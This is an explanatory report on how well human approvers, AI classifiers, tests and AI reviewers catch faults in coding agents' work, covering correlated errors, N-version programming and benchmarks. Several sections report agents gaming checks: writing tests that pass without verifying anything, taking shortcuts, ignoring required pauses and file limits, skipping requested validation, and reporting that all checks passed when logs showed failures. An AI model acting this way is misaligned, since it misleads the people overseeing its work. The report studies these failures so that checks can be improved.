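The largest comparison of people and AI on the same material is of individual agent actions. Coding agents often ask for permission before running a command. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an AI classifier would make most of these decisions by default for many customers. The classifier tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

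Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands actually ran. The classifier judged the same commands.

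Anthropic published the totals and the number of cases in which only the person or only the classifier blocked the command. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89 percent. The share people stopped fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

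The gap is so large that it would probably remain under most changes to the test's design. Still, the testers had less reason to be careful than developers would on their own machines, since the code was not theirs and a mistake would have no consequences for them. Anthropic also sells the product it tested.

The experiment gives no false alarm rate because every command in the comparison was dangerous. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, says that the classifier blocked something in about 10 percent of its sessions, but doesn't say how often the blocks were correct. A false alarm may do little harm if the agent can find another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

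Anthropic also had a model rate the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using data from customers who had agreed to share it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. These figures agree with the experiment but are much weaker evidence, because they cover only flagged sessions and customers chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work.

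Approving a command is very different from reviewing finished work. A permission request interrupts someone in the middle of another task, and it may be one of dozens that day. The person has to decide whether one command is dangerous, often without needing to know what the finished program should do. A code reviewer does need to know that, and sets aside time to read the whole change. A classifier's success with commands is therefore weak evidence that an AI model could approve a pull request.

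Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of requests to run a command but 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts work. Many of the rejected plans may have been sound but not what the user wanted. But the difference suggests that people don't simply approve whatever an agent proposes. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

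## Whether several checks together make up for what each one misses

Claude Opus 5 missed more than a quarter of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, and people missed most of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. If no single check catches enough faults, a team can run several on the same change. How much this helps depends on how the team combines the results and on whether the checks miss the same faults.

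### When each check runs

*Harness engineering for coding agent users* recommends running each check as early as its speed and cost allow, because errors take less work to fix when they are found early. Linters, fast tests and a basic AI review can run before the agent commits a change. A broader AI review of how the change fits into the whole system can wait until the change is merged into the main code.

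Some problems build up over many changes that each looked fine. Böckeler looks for these with slower, scheduled reviews. On her dashboard, one AI review worked through her company's security checklist, and another checked whether the application's data handling followed rules such as never sending user names to the web pages. Other sensors can monitor the product in use by tracking response times and error rates, or by having an AI model judge a sample of the product's answers.

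In the online shop, a type checker might run within seconds, and the test suite might run before the merge. A monthly review might reveal that two parts of the code calculate discounts separately, and a monitor might report an order that cost more than the listed price.

This order saves money because the cheap checks catch many faults before the expensive ones run. But a check that runs after the merge can only shorten how long a fault stays in the product.

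### Blocking on any objection or only on agreement

Computational gates usually block a change if any one of them objects. The shop's change has to pass the type checker and the tests, so a single failure is enough to stop it. AI reviewers sometimes have to agree before an objection counts, as when several verifiers vote on each finding on Anthropic's Claude Code team. (Monperrus also wants several agents to agree, but he means that they should all approve a change before it merges, so any one of them could block it.)

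A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. Two checks each miss 40 percent of the faulty changes and wrongly flag 10 percent of the sound ones. Either check alone would let 40 faulty changes through and raise 90 false alarms. Assume for now that the checks' errors are independent, so that when one check is wrong about a change, the other is no more or less likely to be wrong about it.

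- If either check can block a change, a fault gets through only when both miss it. This happens to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the faults, or 16 of them. A sound change passes only if both checks pass it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. The other 19 percent of the 900 sound changes are 171 false alarms.
- If both checks must object, they stop only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of the faults and let 64 through. They both flag a sound change 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time, which makes 9 false alarms.

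Requiring agreement therefore lets through more faults than using one check alone. It makes sense when false alarms take a lot of work to handle and a missed fault does little harm. Blocking on any objection stops 84 faulty and 171 sound changes. If a person had to examine all of them, the team would still be reviewing about a quarter of its changes by hand. If the coding agent handles the objections in its self-correction loop, the false alarms may be acceptable, as long as the agent doesn't damage sound code while responding to them.

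### When both checks miss the same fault

Independence is a generous assumption, because some faults are hard for everyone. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the miss rates of the two checks, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent. The share of faults that both checks miss is then:

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* √( *m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂) )

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for how often two AI models both accept the same false claim. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. In the example, both miss rates are 0.4, so the square root is 0.24. If *r* is 0.5, the result is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28, so 28 of 100 faults get through instead of 16.

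The table also assumes that false alarms have the same correlation as misses.

| Correlation | Either check can block: faults let through | False alarms | Both must object: faults let through | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 171 | 64 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 28 | about 130 | 52 | about 50 |
| 1 | 40 | 90 | 40 | 90 |

If the two checks have a correlation of 1, they always give the same verdict, so the team gains nothing by running the second.

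A check's overall miss rate can also be a poor guide to how many faults it will catch that another check missed. With a correlation of 0.5, the second check misses 28 of the 40 faults that the first one let through, or 70 percent, although it misses only 40 percent of all faults. If the checks run in sequence, the later one mostly receives faults of the kind it is bad at finding.

### Programs written separately that fail together

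Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. This makes the system very reliable if the programs fail independently.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities, working separately, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few common mistakes, mainly in geometry.

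Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Monperrus also wants to end mandatory review, and his proposal relies on agents that fail in different ways. The researchers combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed an initial test. Out of a million inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

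Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and a majority vote easily overrules a lone bad program. The other programs averaged about 173 failures, so voting improved the typical result much less than the drop from 387 to 131 suggests. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

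*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a broader set of tasks, testing 12 mostly older models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved only 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, this fell to 24 percent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. The failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as values at the limit of what the problem allowed, where a second opinion would be most useful.

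Both experiments tested agents on writing programs. A model that misreads a specification when writing a program will probably also misread it when reviewing one, but the amount of overlap could differ.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors between AI judges more directly, though mostly on tasks other than code. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If a panel has *k* judges and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, the number is:

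*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, a hundred such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.5. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but voting could not show which one. A team that blocks output whenever any model objects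 would catch errors that only one model noticed, but it would also block correct output when a single model objected by mistake.

Combining models from different companies may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open models from the same family with pairs from different families, using "probes", simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answers. With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent among individual pairs.

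The formula explains why the choice of family mattered so little. In the example with two checks, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the faults that get through from about 25 to 22. Lowering one check's miss rate from 40 to 30 percent instead would reduce them to about 20. A team should therefore look for an accurate second reviewer first, and prefer a different company's model when the candidates are about equally good.

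It isn't clear whether better models will share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong. But in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tasks, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones. The difference may come from the tasks, since a program can go wrong in many more ways than an answer to an exam question.

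The benchmark by Yang and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how often a person and a model miss the same bugs. It was built so that half of its bugs were ones human reviewers had missed. Claude Opus 5 missed about 20 percent of the bugs the reviewers had caught and 36 percent of those they had missed. About 18 percent of all the bugs were therefore missed by both. If their misses had been independent, this would have been 14 percent, so the correlation is about 0.17. This is lower than the average of 0.39 between the nine AI judges, which suggests that people and models complement each other fairly well. The real correlation between people and models may be higher, because the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody ever found and may include changes that nobody read closely.

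### A model that checks its own work

A model may favour its own output. Hiding the author's name could reduce this bias, but may not be enough if the model recognises its own writing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that researchers have investigated whether models can do this. A model may also have learned something wrong, or never learned something relevant. It would then miss the resulting fault in anyone's code, even with the author's name hidden and a fresh context.

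*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes a way to measure favouritism. Each program counts as 1 if the judge calls it correct and 0 if not. The researchers subtract 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, then average the differences. A judge that approved ten programs, five of them faulty, would score 0.5. A model that scores higher on its own programs than on other models' programs is more lenient toward its own. The score can't replace the miss rate, because wrongly approved and wrongly rejected programs cancel out.

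Checking by the same model can still help. In *MAS-ProVe*, Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini both to run groups of agents and to choose the best of three candidates at each step. These checks raised the average score in 29 of 36 comparisons on competition maths and web research. Many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs, and *MAS-ProVe* concludes that such checking does not help consistently.

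### Separate agents for tests and repairs

When one agent writes both a repair and its test, the two can contain the same mistake. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that fails only when it receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this might repair the function for ordinary lists, write a test with an ordinary list, and conclude from the passing test that it has fixed the bug.

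Two agents divided the work. The test agent writes a test from the bug report and the original code, without ever seeing the fix. An ordinary program then confirms that the test fails on the original code, and locks it so that the repair agent can't change it. The repair agent writes a fix. If the test fails, the agent reads the output and may revise the fix, up to five times.

The evaluation of this system used SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. In the table, the repair agent always used the same small Qwen model, and only the source of the tests changed. The second column shows how often a test failed on the original code and passed on a known correct repair.

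| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| No separate tests | | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| The Qwen model after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own tests | | 69.4% |

The agent did worse with poor tests than with none, presumably because it changed good repairs to satisfy wrong requirements. A team that adds such a sensor without measuring its quality could end up with worse code. When the researchers also trained the repair agent, the trained pair solved 72.6 percent of the issues, compared with 68.3 percent for the trained repair agent alone.

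The two agents can benefit even when both use the same model. With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the share of solved issues rose from 81.5 to 85.7 percent. But on the harder SWE-bench Pro, it rose only from 61.6 to 62.3 percent, although the benchmark's own tests would have raised it to 73.4 percent. Tao and colleagues suggest that the harder issues involve several behaviours, while their test agent concentrated on one.

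They also point out that separate agents are not statistically independent, because both can misread the same bug report. Part of the improvement may come from the extra computation, so the results are better evidence that good tests matter than that separating the two jobs helps.

### A verifier made of four specialists

Checks can also share fewer errors if each one looks for something different. Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, built a verifier from four "agents" that specialise in correctness, security, performance and style. They mostly apply fixed rules, such as limits on nested code and patterns for passwords, so they are closer to computational sensors than to AI reviewers.

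Rajan tested the verifier on 99 code samples, 71 of them faulty. It caught 54 of the faulty samples (76.1 percent) but also flagged 14 of the 28 correct ones (50 percent). Its verdict was right for 68.7 percent of all samples, while calling every sample faulty would have been right for 71.7 percent. The 76 percent detection rate is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. The comparison does not prove that the verifier is worthless, because calling every sample faulty would be useless in practice.

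The main evidence for combining specialists is that, on 29 of the samples, average accuracy rose from 32.8 percent with one specialist to 72.4 percent with all four. However, the correctness specialist alone scored 75.9 percent, better than the full team. The average for single specialists was low because the other three, each working alone, caught one fault in total. Calling all 29 samples faulty would have scored 82.8 percent, more than any combination.

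The paper also contains a theorem that several specialists provide more information than one, assuming their reports are independent once it is known whether the code is faulty. Rajan measured correlations of only 0.05 to 0.25 between the specialists' scores, but acknowledges that this does not test the assumption, because the measurement combined faulty and correct samples. Specialists that rarely find anything can also have weakly correlated scores while adding little information.

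The correctness and performance specialists together scored 79.3 percent, the best of any combination but only one sample more than the correctness specialist got right alone. Adding style to the pair made no difference, and adding security lowered the score to 72.4 percent. Rajan concludes that checking with several agents works, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer four specialists to one good one. Products such as Code Review also give each searching agent a different class of fault to look for. They use much stronger models, but their makers would still need to measure whether dividing the work this way finds more faults.

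### A second company's model

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) objects that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. On paddo's projects, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews changes after Claude has reviewed them. Claude then checks the new findings and discards about a quarter of them as wrong.

Between 20 September and 27 October, paddo's logs record 51 reviews in which a second model checked changes that Claude had already passed. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug. Codex and Grok separately found one that counted a refund twice after a payment timed out. Another bug let one user read a different user's files.

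These numbers are less clear than they look. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, and all the serious bugs came from about ten changes. Developers or agents had added commits between some of the reviews, so Claude could not have found some of the bugs. Its reviews also ran at medium effort. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo only spot-checked them.

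There was also no comparison with a second review by Claude. Böckeler's second review with the same model found a problem that her first had missed, so another run of Claude might have caught some of these bugs. Because Claude decided which findings were valid, it may have discarded real bugs that it could not recognise.

Some of paddo's other tests address the missing comparison. They give models real past changes and grade the results with the tests from the original fix. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four runs, each at a different effort level, while Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. Running the same model again would not have corrected these mistakes. On another change, no model from any company succeeded. These are a few selected cases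 of writing code, but they fit Nogueira and colleagues' results.

### Conflicts, overload and silent sensors

As a team adds sensors, their rules can start to conflict. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, Böckeler limited the length of files and functions, and the agent split the code into smaller pieces in response. This often improved the code, but in the web pages the agent passed values through longer and longer chains of small components, some of which ended up with a worrying number of inputs. Each rule was reasonable, but together they led the agent to move complexity to a place that neither rule measured. She did not see enough cases to judge how well agents handle such trade-offs.

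Sensors can also produce too much feedback. Whenever Böckeler activated a new set of rules, the tool reported more supposed problems, some important and some irrelevant. AI reviewers can keep raising issues indefinitely. According to paddo, one pull request at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the company's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. On paddo's own largest pull request, every round found more refund bugs, some possibly introduced by the previous round's fixes.

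A sensor that reports nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose the shop's team renames a folder, but a dependency rule still refers to the old name. The rule will never fail again, and the clean report will look like good news. Böckeler asks how a team can tell whether a sensor never fires because quality is high or because detection is poor.

A team can estimate how much a sensor misses by planting known faults and counting how many it catches. Mutation testing does this for test suites, and the same method works for linters and review agents. In a small trial, a sensor could catch all 30 planted faults and still have a miss rate of 10 percent, since a sensor with that miss rate would catch all 30 about 4 percent of the time. The team should also include correct changes to measure false alarms. If it runs all its checks on the same planted faults, it can count the faults that get past all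 of them without assuming that the checks fail independently.

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. According to paddo, Anthropic instead turns each past incident into a test case for its AI reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer only if its test score improves. Past incidents are more realistic, but they include only faults that someone eventually noticed.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. A team gives the models a claim and its opposite, for example that a discount code works on its expiry date and that the shop refuses it on that date. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their worked example, two models both accept 10 false claims out of 100. For six of these claims, both models also accept the opposite, so the contradiction reveals the mistake. For the other four, both models reject the opposite,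 so the test can't distinguish their shared mistake from agreement on the right answer.

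## Whether a check can tell that the agent built the wrong thing

Running several checks on a change helps only if at least one of them compares it with the right answer. A type checker compares code with the rules of the language, a linter with limits someone chose, and a test with an expected result. A review agent compares the work with the request, or with its own interpretation of it. If the standard a check uses is missing, vague or mistaken, the check still runs and can report success.

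### A missing or disputed standard

A project's existing tests describe what the program did before a change. If nobody adds a test for the new behaviour, an agent can pass the whole suite by changing nothing.

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, had three AI models attempt 212 small changes that people had already made to eight open-source projects. GPT-4o produced 75 patches for one of these projects, FFmpeg, which processes audio and video. The researchers could run FFmpeg's test suite on 56 of the patches, and all 56 passed. But two doctoral students inspected all 75 and judged only 10 correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passing patches were wrong. In eight of the 75, the model had changed nothing. Across the seven projects with a test suite, at least 64 of GPT-4o's 124 passing patches were wrong.

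The study appeared in April 2026, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and each model had one attempt and could not run the tests. A current agent would write correct patches far more often, but the test suites would be no better at detecting incorrect ones, because people often fix a bug without adding a test for it.

Sometimes the description of a change conflicts with the human developer's code. In another of the 212 changes, the description specified that a new function should return 0 if its input was of the wrong type, but the human's code returned -1. All three models followed the description, though their code failed to compile for other reasons. A test based on either standard would reject code that followed the other, so someone has to decide which is right.

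### Code and tests that share a misunderstanding

Suppose the online shop's owner asks an agent for "10 percent off when a customer buys three or more of an item". She means three of the same item. The agent takes it to mean three items of any kind, and writes this:

```python
def bulk_discount(basket: list[Line]) -> int:
    items = sum(line.quantity for line in basket)
    if items >= 3:
        return total(basket) // 10
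    return 0

def test_bulk_discount():
    assert bulk_discount([Line("mug", 3, 10)]) == 3
    assert bulk_discount([Line("mug", 2, 10)]) == 0
    assert bulk_discount([Line("mug", 1, 10), Line("plate", 2, 10)]) == 3
```

Each `Line` holds a product, a quantity and a price in dollars. In the last assertion, a customer with one mug and two plates gets a discount, which the owner did not want.

The types are correct and the function is short, so the type checker and linter find no problems. The tests pass and cover every statement and branch. They would also score well in mutation testing, since changing `>=` to `>` makes the first assertion fail. The agent could even prove that the function gives a discount exactly when the basket contains three or more items.

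A review agent might not help either. If it reads only the coding agent's summary, "adds 10 percent off baskets of three or more items", it will find that the code matches the summary. If it also reads the owner's own sentence, it has a good chance of noticing that the code does something different. But the owner didn't say whether a customer who buys three mugs and a lamp should get the discount on the lamp, and the review agent can't work that out by reading more carefully.

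The AI-written tests in Hamidi and colleagues' experiment often had the same weakness. Agents' tests can also make unneeded work look required, as when an agent adds a feature nobody requested and then writes a test for it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,724 agent patches that had solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified and counted 2,717 unneeded edits in them. In a simulation, the researchers removed every edit if the agent's own tests still passed without it. This removed 69.9 percent of the unneeded edits, but 22.7 percent stayed because the agent's tests failed without them.

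The agents' tests were also too weak. Only 57.5 percent of the edits that the simulation removed were unneeded, and 12.6 percent of the patches no longer passed the study's reference tests afterwards. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) therefore recommends recording where each test came from and what behaviour it checks. If an agent wrote a test and used it while repairing the code, passing that test is not an independent assessment of the repair.

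### The failures on Böckeler's list

In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler says that sensors sometimes catch misdiagnosed problems, unnecessary features and misunderstood instructions, but not reliably enough to reduce supervision. She lists overengineering both with these failures and among the faults that models can partly detect, so her two categories overlap.

Whether a feature is unnecessary depends on what the user needs, and whether a diagnosis is right depends on what went wrong. The finished code may not include this information.

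Most people Böckeler sees giving agents a lot of autonomy check functional behaviour by writing a specification, which may be only a short prompt, and confirming that the AI-written tests pass with reasonably high coverage. They may also use mutation testing, and they try the program by hand. She thinks this puts too much faith in the AI-written tests, and that checks on behaviour are not yet good enough for people to reduce supervision and manual testing.

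She wrote this in April 2026, and review agents have since become much better at finding bugs. That improvement may not carry over fully to her list, because a person had already identified every bug in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, so somebody knew what the code should have done.

### Work that passes but that maintainers would reject

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often maintainers would accept AI-written patches that pass a benchmark's tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written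 patches, and METR treated that rate as a perfect score to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency.

Even with this allowance, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

Some rejected patches did not solve the problem, some broke other code, and some only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Only a failure to solve the problem clearly means that the agent built the wrong thing, so "half" overstates how often the agents misunderstood their task. Still, The Decoder reports that many of the rejected patches had functional errors.

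The models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, could not respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company, which created the benchmark, stopped using it in February because some tests were flawed and models had seen some of the material in training.

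*SWE-Gate* (September 2026) is a benchmark of 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects. It turns real review comments into constraints and tests them separately from whether the code works. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, but 221 of those (34 percent) broke a constraint. The result is also hopeful for sensors, because it shows that a program can check some of what reviewers ask for once someone has stated it.

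The newest figures, from October, are in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) by Cognition, which also sells a coding agent, Devin. Open-source maintainers wrote the benchmark's tasks for their own projects, along with the criteria for a mergeable solution. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and the others receive a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent, while no other model in the comparison reached 30 percent. These are average scores, not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge, so they cannot show whether the gap METR found has narrowed.

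Many of the criteria concern requirements that the request doesn't state but an agent could infer. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both, much as the shop's agent should have noticed the telephone-order page. Cognition says that models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints, and that people therefore have to intervene.

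Stricter criteria can also separate agents that otherwise look similar. Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points on the previous version of the benchmark and by 19 points on the new one, though the new tasks are also larger.

Some blocking criteria concern faults that no test of current behaviour could detect. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a new function to print every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these warnings would go there.

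Maintainers also accept changes that later need fixes. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the human ones. If 10 percent of the human changes had needed a fix, about 15 percent of the agents' changes would have needed one. Most fixes to the agents' changes came from the same agent that wrote the original change.

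### What a passing result can hide

A check on the finished code also can't show whether the agent followed instructions while working. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark, examined the full record of each session. It used 16 programming scenarios, many from interviews about developers' recent work, and ran each with two simulated users, one relaxed and one rude. Programs checked the result where possible, for example by running tests or confirming that the agent had not changed other files. An AI judge then read the session and scored it on several qualities.

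| Agent's model | Sessions that passed the formal checks | Score for following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (in Claude Code) | 90.6% | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.5% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.9% | 52 |

The columns use different scales, so the difference between their scores is meaningless, but the models rank differently in each. Sonnet 4.6 passed more of the formal checks than Opus 4.7 but followed instructions less well. DeepSeek V4 Flash finished more work than the larger model in its family, partly by ignoring required pauses and limits on which files it could edit.

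The judges also found sessions in which an agent took brittle shortcuts, skipped a validation step the user had asked for, or reported that all checks had passed when the log showed failures. Podivilov and colleagues do not count how often each of these happened in sessions with a passing result. They work for Explyt, which makes a coding assistant. The study had only 32 sessions per agent. A single AI model gave all the scores in the table, and the study has no formal comparison with human judges.

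### What repeated attempts do

A self-correction loop can mislead a team because passing the same check is weaker evidence on a harder task. Suppose a check passes 95 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. If 60 percent of attempts are right, then 57 right answers and 8 wrong ones pass out of every 100 attempts, so 88 percent of the passing work is right. On a harder task, only 10 percent of attempts might be right. The same check would then pass 9.5 right answers and 18 wrong ones per 100 attempts, so only 35 percent of the passing work would be right.

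Now let the agent try each task up to five times, stopping when it passes. Assume that every attempt has the same chance of being right. For 1,000 tasks of each kind, the approximate results are:

| | Tasks that pass | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, one attempt | 650 | 570 | 80 |
| Easier tasks, up to five attempts | 990 | 870 | 120 |
| Harder tasks, one attempt | 275 | 95 | 180 |
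| Harder tasks, up to five attempts | 800 | 280 | 520 |

Retries don't change the share of passing work that is right for either kind of task, but they almost triple the number of wrong results that pass on the harder tasks. Without retries, most of those tasks would have failed visibly, and someone could have looked into them. If a team had equal numbers of both kinds, the overall share of its passing work that is right would fall from 72 to 64 percent, because most retries are on the harder tasks.

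Real attempts are not independent. A good error message makes the next attempt more likely to be right, but an agent that has misread a request will probably misread it again. If its tests contain the same misreading, they will pass that wrong answer every time instead of 20 percent of the time.

Podivilov and colleagues ran one mid-range model, GLM-5.1, five times on each of their 32 sessions. It passed the formal checks in 72.5 percent of runs. It passed at least once in 31 sessions, but all five times in only 15. If a team reran the agent until it passed and recorded only the final result, the agent would appear to succeed in 97 percent of sessions without being any more reliable.

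With a stricter check that passed only 5 percent of wrong answers, 68 percent of the passing work on the harder tasks would be right, up from 35 percent.

### How often agents satisfy a check without doing the task

There is no good estimate of how often agents do this deliberately, because intent is hard to establish. The available rates are for particular outcomes and vary with the model and the check. In Wynter's experiment, for example, the strongest model deleted the new feature in about a third of its runs when it worked alone, but deleted no files when a checker reported deletions.

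Agents can also add tests that check very little. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for slow code, in pull requests from the first half of 2025. The agents changed tests in more than a third of the fixes, but only one fix in nine included a performance test. In most of the merged fixes, the added tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not show that the fix had worked. The study found no link between including a test and getting the fix merged.

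*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), a different framework from the July benchmark of the same name, measures how agents arrive at passing work. It compared 1,136 passing runs with other successful runs on the same tasks and classed 10.7 percent as "lucky passes", in which the agent repeated similar edits blindly, broke things it had already fixed, skipped verification or worked in a confused order. The rate ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 percent across eight models, the newest from early 2026. All of these patches passed the benchmark's tests, so this is not a rate of cheating or of wrong answers. But an agent that reaches a passing result by trial and error depends heavily on the tests to reject its wrong attempts.

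### Examples that a person approves

One remedy is to show a person what the program does instead of how it does it. Böckeler's colleagues call this pattern "approved fixtures". The shop's owner might receive this list, in which mugs and plates cost $10 each and a lamp costs $100:

| Basket | Discount |
|---|---|
| 3 mugs | $3 |
| 2 mugs | $0 |
| 1 mug, 2 plates | $3 |
| 3 mugs, 1 lamp | $13 |

She would probably notice the mistake in the third row, and she would have to decide about the lamp when she reached the fourth. After she corrects and approves the list, a program compares every later version of the code with it. This checks the agent's work against a standard that the agent did not write, and she doesn't need to read any code.

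According to *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, some teams get good results from this pattern, but it suits some areas better than others and does not solve the whole problem of test quality. It works well for a price calculation, which has short inputs and outputs. It would be harder to use for a fault that appears only when two customers buy the last lamp at the same moment. Someone also has to think of the examples that would reveal a mistake. If the agent chooses them and leaves out the mixed baskets, the owner will see nothing wrong in the list and approve it. The team should prevent the agent from editing the approved list, and keep it short enough that people read it.

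### Test scenarios that the agent can't see

A team can also keep some tests where the agent can't read or change them, as some companies already do. The agent then can't write code that merely fits the expected results. If someone else wrote the tests from the owner's request, the tests may also catch the agent's misreading of it, unless that person misread it in the same way.

Hidden tests can reject good work too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that software projects write tests to confirm one particular change. Such tests may be too strict for a different but equally valid solution. A test might require an exact error message that wasn't in the request. For some tasks, Lu and colleagues therefore have a model adapt the tests to superficial details such as function names before running them. This makes the tests fairer but also makes the check partly inferential.

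The task writer also tests each set of criteria before it is used. They try to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, as a lazy or hostile programmer might, then write a valid solution unlike the original to see if it fails. A team could test its own gates the same way.

FrontierCode also requires the agent's own tests to fail on the original code. This check would catch the empty tests in *Merged, Not Measured*, but not the shop's faulty test, which fails on the old code only because that code had no bulk discount.

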